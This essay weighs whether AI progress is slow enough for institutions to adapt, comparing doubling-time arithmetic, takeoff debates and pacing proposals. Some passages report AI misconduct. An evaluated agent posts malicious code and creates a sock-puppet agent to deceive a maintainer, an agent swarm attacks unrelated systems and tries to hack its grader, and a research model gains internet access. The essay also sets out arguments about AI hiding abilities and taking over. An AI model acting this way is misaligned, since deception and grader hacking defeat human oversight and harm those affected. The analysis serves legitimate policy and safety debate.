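# Is AI progress slow enough for institutions to adapt? The arguments, the trends and the expert surveys

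## What "slow enough" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and governments, courts, companies and schools have had to respond while it was still changing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, took only four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Many people expect society to cope with AI because it arrives step by step, each model only somewhat better than the one before. They are assuming that progress is both gradual and slow, but either can be true without the other.

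### Gradual and slow

Progress is gradual when it comes in many small steps, and slow when it takes a long time. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. Alexander was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Spread evenly, that is a little over two percentage points a month, so the change would be gradual but would still take less than one US presidential term.

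Progress can also be slow on average without being gradual, as it would be if AI barely improved for twenty years and then leapt ahead in a week. Gradual progress gives institutions warning, since each model is a preview of the next, and slow progress gives them time to act on that warning. A regulator needs the warning to know what to prepare for and the time to finish a rule before the problem arrives.

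Much of the confusion comes from the word "takeoff", which usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In the scheme of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarized by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Christiano took as the starting point. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be an upheaval, and it could easily count as moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

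*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* suggests that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI at every stage is already helping to build the next. It is clearest to use "slow" and "fast" for the length of a takeoff and "gradual" for the size of its steps. In its textbook, the French AI safety centre CeSIA says the main advantage of a slow takeoff is that people who find a fault in their safety methods have time to correct it before AI becomes much more powerful. A gradual takeoff may still be too fast to give them that time.

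### What counts as adapting

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or spread into everyday use. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them when they happen, or remedying the results.

The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies the scheme to spear phishing, in which a scammer tailors an email to one victim. If an AI system could do most of this work unaided, criminal penalties and checks on who may use the system would help avoid the scams. Better mail filters would be a defence, as would a bank clerk who phones the customer before releasing a large transfer. Refunds and fraud investigations would be remedies.

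Institutional responses differ considerably in what they require. A law requires legislators to notice the problem, agree on a text and fund its enforcement. A safety standard requires engineers to agree on a test, and then buyers or regulators to insist on it. When an AI system finds a flaw in widely used software, a programmer may write the patch in an afternoon, but the people who run the affected machines still have to install it. Retraining a workforce requires courses, teachers and students who can afford months without full pay.

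Response time is the interval between the first clear sign of a new capability and a working answer to it. A statute without an enforcement budget does not count as a working answer, and neither does a patch that nobody has downloaded.

### How far AI moves before the answer arrives

Response time can now be set against the speed of AI. Take some measure of capability that doubles every d months, and an institution that needs L months to respond. In L months there are L/d doublings, each of which multiplies the measure by two, so by the time the answer is in place the measure has grown by a factor of

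2^(L/d).

For a three-year response, L is 36. If the measure doubles every 24 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it grows about 2.8 times over those three years. At a doubling time of 7 months it grows about 35 times, and at 4 months 512 times. The last two rates come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, after an earlier trend of every seven.

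Suppose models can do one-hour tasks when a legislature takes up a bill. If task length doubles every 24 months, three years later they can do tasks of just under three hours, and the bill's authors would probably still recognise the technology they wrote about. If it doubles every 7 months, they can do tasks that take most of a working week, and if it doubles every 4 months, they can do tasks that take about thirteen working weeks.

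The table gives the growth factor for several stylised response times. The examples in brackets only suggest an order of magnitude.

| Response time | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (an urgent patch) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 months (a revised standard) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 36 months (a law) | 2.8 | 35 | 512 |
| 60 months (a retrained workforce) | 5.7 | 380 | 32,768 |

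The columns are nearly the same in the top row but very different in the bottom one. A shorter doubling time is a nuisance for people who patch software and a much more serious problem for people who write laws or plan education, so a single answer to whether "institutions" can keep up is likely to be wrong about some of them.

The factor depends only on the ratio of L to d, so dividing both by ten leaves it unchanged. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the same point without algebra in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They observe that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But they argue that technology can speed up while human thought and learning do not, and while many institutions keep to rigid schedules, which makes it harder to adapt.

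Rearranging the formula gives a deadline. If a rule stays useful until the measure has grown by a factor k, the institution has d × log2(k) months to put the rule in place. A rule that can tolerate a fourfold increase allows two doublings, which take 48 months at the slowest of the three rates, 14 at the middle one and 8 at the fastest. If an institution cannot meet the deadline, either it has to become quicker or somebody has to make d larger by slowing the growth. A joint statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in full calls the second option "the option to buy time".

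### What the formula leaves out

Harm need not rise 512-fold just because task length does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects society when companies turn better methods into products and people adopt them, and that each of these stages has its own speed limit. If they are right, the doubling time that matters for most purposes is adoption's, which may be far longer than capability's.

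Harm can also increase faster than the measure does. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether smooth progress in technology brings smooth effects, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the first nuclear reactor as a counterexample. An hour before that pile of uranium and graphite became critical, it was almost critical and did next to nothing. Whether the effects are smooth or sudden depends on the kind of harm. Job losses across an economy require thousands of employers to change how they work, whereas a cyberattack requires one attacker with access to one sufficiently capable model.

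Institutions can also start before the first clear sign. A head start of h months reduces the factor to 2^((L−h)/d). With a 4-month doubling time, starting a three-year task two years early cuts the factor from 512 to 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early work on institutions that are slow to design, and they think some agreements, such as those to share power, are feasible only before AI accelerates. A more modest option is to test models before release, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents as a way to give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. Starting early requires guessing which capability is coming, and a wrong guess can leave institutions with a detailed rule for a problem that never arises.

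Finally, L itself can shrink. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. Its leaders added an interim update later that year, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. More frequent updates shorten the first stage of a response, in which officials learn what has changed, but drafting, voting and enforcement take as long as before.

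### What the answer depends on

Whether progress is slow enough therefore depends on how fast AI is improving now, whether that rate will hold, and how fast institutions respond. Researchers can measure the present rate, and past laws and standards give some guide to response times, but the future rate is harder to estimate. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

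If the rate of progress changes while an institution is responding, the institution's plans can be far off. Suppose a legislature needs three years to act and plans for a 7-month doubling time, but the doubling time falls to 4 months halfway through. The measure then grows about 134 times over the three years, instead of the 35 times the legislature expected.

An expert survey can show what informed people believe about the future of AI, how widely they disagree and how their opinions change from year to year, but not whether they are right. People who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting, and there is even less reason to assume they understand legislatures. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and a small change of wording can shift the answers. Survey results also go out of date. If a year passes between the questions and publication, a capability that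 doubles every four months will have grown eightfold.

Reports of such surveys usually lead with the median forecast, the middle answer when all are put in order. Suppose five researchers are asked by what year AI is as likely as not to manage some task, and they answer 2028, 2031, 2036, 2060 and 2100. The median is 2036. The average is 2051 because the two late answers raise it, which is why researchers prefer the median. But 2036 is not a consensus. Two of the five see at least even odds by 2031, and even the researcher who answered 2036 sees a 50% chance that AI will manage the task before then, so a government that needs three years to respond would be unwise to wait until 2033 to start.

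Some studies put the same questions to superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in past tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. They have shown skill at weighing evidence but usually know less about AI than AI experts do. Their accuracy on elections and wars may not carry over to AI, because people disagree about how fast it is changing.

People who have looked at much the same evidence reach different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policy interventions, and they want policy to focus on resilience.

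Amodei thinks capabilities are advancing faster than the work of making them safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed pacing, which means slowing improvement without halting it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers will drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which would be too fast for institutions that learn by trial and error. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

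## The case that gradual progress gives societies time

People who expect society to keep up with AI do not all expect the same future. In 2018 Christiano foresaw an economy changing so fast that nobody could overlook it. Narayanan and Kapoor foresee workplaces and public services taking decades to reorganise themselves around AI. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, intends to build machines smarter than people, and argued in 2023 that releasing weaker ones first was the best way to get there. They nevertheless rely on much the same argument:

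1. Early AI systems show the coming problems in mild form.
2. People notice those problems.
3. People can do something about them.
4. They do it before the severe form arrives.

None of them states the argument in exactly these words, and each defends some steps better than others. But the argument needs all four steps. For example, a government that understands a threat but finishes its defences a year too late will still suffer the harm.

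### Early systems show the coming problems in mild form

Christiano defends this step most fully, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that weaker AI will transform the world before very powerful AI exists, and he defines this slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in any single year. His first reason is that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it earlier. His second is that a cruder version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, would have almost as much impact as a better one. He thinks the history of technology supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

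Competition for profit should keep the steps in AI progress small. In a passage he later argued over with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines that a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, somebody would probably have raised half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because it would have earned them enormous profits during those six months. He likewise expects a cruder AI to improve itself slowly before a better one does so quickly.

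AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in an existing trend are rare, which gives the argument some historical support. But it treats cases where a quantity first rises from zero, such as the first scooter, separately. The finding therefore may not apply to new kinds of harm, which also start from zero.

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees are close to humans in evolutionary terms but have had far less effect on the world, so a slightly cruder version of AGI might be about as useful as a chimpanzee. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will select each AI for its usefulness. Yudkowsky answers that the comparison still shows that a small change in a mind's design can open up a huge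 range of abilities. He also asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Bitcoin is a weak comparison in one respect, because hardly anyone was trying to build it in 2008, while some of the world's richest companies are competing to build better AI. Somebody is therefore likely to build any intermediate version that makes money. Competitors can still overlook an idea. *Foom and Doom 1* concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are extreme, but gives wheels on suitcases as an invention that people could have had many years earlier. A commenter replied that even a wholly new kind of AI would take a reasonable time to pass through the range of human ability, and would probably work first on enormous computing clusters. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports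 that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Deception is a harder case, because a system that can deceive people may have a reason to hide that ability. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. However, at least one system has attempted deception before it could reliably avoid detection. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user and tried to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Because the deception came to light,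 researchers have an early example to study, but they cannot count the attempts that testers have missed.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI's effects on society can't be predicted from the technology alone, because they emerge from complex interactions between people and technology. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that some people developed while talking to flattering chatbots, but the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the mild form of a social problem may appear only after millions of people are using the product. They conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly to surprises rather than rely on prediction.

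### People notice

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, sets out a plan to release successively more powerful systems, an approach usually called iterative deployment. The company would learn from how people used each system and adjust, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Policymakers and the public would experience the benefits and downsides for themselves while the stakes were still relatively low. OpenAI argued that planning without this experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

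The approach doesn't specify how long to wait between releases. In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld its language model GPT-2 and released only a smaller version, citing the risk that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now regards this as "outsized caution" that came from seeing AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He says the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts appreciated the care at the time. Both sides favour releasing models in steps, but a company that studies each step for months gives outsiders far more time to notice problems than one that releases its next model within weeks.

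People may not see a capability even after it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released the first of its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Many users, and presumably many officials, had therefore been judging AI by systems well behind the best ones on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that experts disagree about things they could in principle observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects.

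Yudkowsky objects that people may misread a warning. He imagines an early system that has begun to avoid whatever its operators would detect as bad. The operators may well conclude that they have trained a good AI, when it has instead learned what they can detect. He was also pessimistic about politicians. Christiano had written that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out", and Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the world was supposedly freaking out about Covid too. He said that regulators had kept to their leisurely pace, and that rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

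Covid's daily death counts made it an obvious emergency, so it is a fair test of how institutions treat one. Christiano's scenario would be even harder to ignore, since an economy growing at 19% a year would show up in wages, prices and tax receipts. But those signs depend on AI spreading quickly through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it will spread slowly. If they are right, governments get more time but lose the economic warning that Christiano was counting on. His forecast of early upheaval is therefore hard to combine with their forecast of slow adoption.

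### People can do something about them

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for confidence is that a new capability affects society only after a long chain of events. They divide the chain into four stages, and Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay use software as an example. Researchers invent large language models, and companies turn them into products such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps of their own. Finally, habits and organisations adapt, perhaps to the point where people expect software made just for them. Somebody can intervene at each stage. For example, a regulator can set conditions on the product, or an employer can restrict how staff use it.

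*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents avoidance, defence and remedy as a crucial complement to controlling which capabilities developers build and who gets them. All three can work even after a capability has spread. Suppose somebody releases a forged recording of a candidate two days before an election. A criminal penalty might have deterred the forger. Broadcasters who check recordings before airing them would limit the forgery's reach, and an electoral court could order a new vote if it had plainly changed the result. These measures don't require control over the model that made the recording. A country also needs to be able to devise and carry out such measures, a capacity the paper calls resilience.

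OpenAI has adopted the same language. Its *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which it says became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems such as seatbelts around it. The comparison is less reassuring given how long that adaptation took. Ford put the Model T on sale in 1908, the US government did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, and a great many people died on the roads in the meantime.

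Slow institutions can also weaken this argument, because the inertia that delays their adoption of AI also delays their defences. To show why technologies spread slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Similarly, a hospital that takes five years to approve an AI diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable computers, while criminals who attack those computers face no such approval process. Slow diffusion therefore protects people best when the harm comes from the same organisations that are slow to adopt AI, such as employers that automate jobs or courts that rely on faulty software.

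Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that adaptation will be easy, and they have begun to identify which barriers need reform. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that criminals and terrorists may misuse AI, but point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. As a reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell notes, their argument does not rule out laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

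### They do it before the severe form arrives

The 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute forecasts slow change as the median outcome but gives no probabilities. Safety is one reason it expects change to be slow. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, an organisation has to find out how a system fails before relying on it, and the failures can be hard to see. One example in the essay is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was using evidence that somebody had diagnosed the infection.

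Organisations also slow adoption, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's main example is electrification. By its account, factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Owners gained little by just swapping a steam engine for an electric one. They benefited when they reorganised the whole factory around the flow of production, and then changed how they hired, trained and managed people to suit. Better motors would not have shortened that process much. Adoption also takes time because each user has to learn what a new tool is good for, and because changes to laws or professional rules require many people to agree.

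Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change how plausible people find their thesis. They say the same about AI that improves itself, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. Their position is therefore hard to refute with benchmark scores, though adoption figures could still count against it.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list the essays in which they have since developed the framework. One from May 2025 argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. A 2026 essay, written with a co-author, argues that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. Another from that year, by the two alone, argues that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't. In August 2026 they concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research,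 though a few months of progress could overturn that finding.

Critics doubt that the past is a good guide. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. People took forty years to reorganise factory work around the motor, and the motor could not help them do it. AI can already draft plans, write software and train staff, which may shorten some delays, but it cannot shorten a statutory consultation period or the years a hospital needs to track patients' outcomes.

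Misuse needs a separate argument, because a criminal can cause harm long before most businesses have adopted AI. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made one in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls dramatically once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner thinks governments cannot indefinitely stop a given capability from spreading, at least not without increasingly invasive surveillance. But they can prepare during the time between its appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

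During that interval, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests they could help the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their best models private for longer, so that openly available equivalents arrive later. Researchers can also lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

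Suppose, for illustration, that trials reveal a dangerous capability six months before it reaches the frontier, and that anyone can run it two years after that. Defenders then have a buffer of 30 months, which is enough to revise a safety standard but not to pass a law that takes three years. If companies delayed open release by another six months, the law would pass just in time. If trials reveal a new dangerous capability every six months, defenders are working on five at once. If they reveal one every three months, defenders are working on ten, even though the buffer for each is still 30 months. Faster progress can therefore overwhelm a health ministry or a security agency even when the lag between private and public models stays the same.

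Toner acknowledges this weakness, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. She adds that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The idea also depends on companies being able to keep criminals from stealing their private models or misusing them through paid services.

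The time between the mild form and the severe one may be short even if every step is small. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which AI greatly surpasses people within a year of being able to do every human job. In that model, societies have about four years from the point when AI can do a fifth of jobs to recognise the change, agree on a response and put it into effect. OpenAI, which argued for gradual release, had a similar worry in 2023. It expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", and said that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

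OpenAI has since narrowed the claim further. Its *AI progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought in which AI is a "normal technology", people have a chance to adapt, and conventional public policy works. OpenAI puts AI at around present levels of capability in that category, along with most developers and open-source models.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano thought a slow takeoff would cause upheaval early enough to serve as a warning. In 2018 he pictured the last stages of AGI development happening in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He contrasted this with the view that the world would change little until one developer suddenly pulled ahead.

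In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The journalist Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hoped it was lower because governments might slow development down.

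Christiano gave shorter-term figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, at about one in three. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He said of that work, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

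His warning is compatible with the claim about early signs. According to Wells, he said the previous three to six months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something really bad. But he told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things were starting to go wrong and respond appropriately. He also feared that slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance would be very risky, since somebody might steal a powerful system while its developer was holding it back for safety.

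His new timetable also fits poorly with his old definition. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 standard, because output is nowhere near doubling in four years. But he had always allowed for that possibility, and he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, so he still thinks it will probably take longer.

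Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI, such as these, are too unreliable to guide policy. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard, even if its goals differ from those of its makers. Toner is less confident. She left AI takeover out of her argument for adaptation because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

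## The case that even steady progress is too fast and should be slowed

Gradual release shows people what AI does, but by the time they have seen it, they may find it hard to change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, companies, workers and sometimes whole cities depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time road deaths and exhaust fumes were the obvious problems, people had arranged their towns and working lives around driving.

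OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger models addresses only half of the dilemma, because people learn about the effects earlier but also come to depend on the technology earlier. A tax office that discovers a serious fault in its AI system after three years may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to do the work without it. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help much, and advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Similarly, people who want to slow AI want society to have more time between learning enough to act and becoming too dependent to change course.

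In 2011 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described how law falls behind technology, which he called the pacing problem. Legislators tend to write statutes as if technology stood still, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to revise their rules. For instance, a 1986 US statute let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Its drafters assumed that anyone who left a message on a server that long had abandoned it, and the rule remained in place for decades after that stopped being true.

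Some AI laws have become outdated much sooner. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower. Better algorithms had undermined California's threshold little more than a year after the state enacted it, and they would eventually undermine a lower one too. Marchant and his colleagues mostly looked for ways to make law more adaptable, such as clauses that end a rule unless legislators renew it, but the other way to close the gap between law and technology is to slow the technology.

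### Harm that sets off no alarm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, argues that the harm from AI may never become obvious, whereas Collingridge and Marchant both assume that harm eventually does. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well so far partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have needed them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI systems can fill those roles better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to serve human interests disappears.

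People could lose influence over their society without any AI rebelling. Suppose companies automate their offices because their competitors have. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that run AI, so it has more reason to listen to those companies. They lobby for rules that make automation easier, and citizens who might object get much of their news and advice from AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes reinforce one another, so people who have lost influence in the economy cannot count on politics to restore it. They point to states that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can neglect their people because they do not depend on their people's work.

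The argument that gradual progress gives societies time to adapt depends on people noticing early harm. But each step in AI progress can look like an ordinary gain in efficiency, so without a clear first sign of harm, societies may never start to respond.

The evidence that people would lose influence once economies and armies no longer needed them is mostly historical analogy, and some history suggests they would keep it. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies court them. But pensioners live under institutions that working people sustain, and no democracy has yet had an economy that needed almost no human workers. Slowing AI would not prevent this harm by itself, because people could lose the same influence more slowly. It would help only if people used the time to measure how much influence they were losing and to protect what remained.

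### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide far more evidence about what can go wrong. In Collingridge's terms, people have only recently learned enough about AI to steer it. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

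Two developments in 2026 convinced Amodei. He writes that AI advanced drastically faster from roughly that summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and he says it has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The other development was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network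 of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other companies, including his own, had seen similar but less severe incidents.

Someone who trusts gradual progress could reply that this was the mild early failure they had predicted, and that it did alert people. But the severe form might follow within six to twelve months, and most laws take far longer than that. The case for urgency depends heavily on those dates, which come from one executive's worry rather than a measured trend.

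Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, working inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these could be verified. Agreements between companies are harder because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output, and Amodei expects some to need government support.

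### Five principles for a law

In Part 2 of the essay, from November 2026, Amodei outlined US legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
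2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
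5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

States could go further in most areas. Amodei adds that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The waiting period is the most novel of these ideas. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. During those days its staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 60 days and depends on each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, cutting the rate of progress by about a fifth. A 60-day wait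 would halve the rate, and a 90-day wait would cut it by 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

### Pauses and delays so far

Companies have already paused some of their work for short periods. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

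A company can evidently pause much faster than a legislature can act, and can use the time to fix a specific fault. But OpenAI's pauses did not slow its competitors. Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model in September, the month OpenAI's second pause began.

Anthropic then announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Parekh adds that over a hundred technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who already had. Amodei describes these steps as experiments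 and does not promise to keep them.

A one-time pause achieves much less than a lasting slowdown. With a four-month doubling time, capability grows 512-fold during the three years a law takes. If progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at its old rate, capability would still grow about 400-fold. Lengthening the doubling time to eight months would reduce that growth to about 23-fold.

### Limits on pretraining loss

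To slow progress by agreement, companies need a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes using pretraining loss. He published the company's own figures going back to GPT-3.5 to start the discussion.

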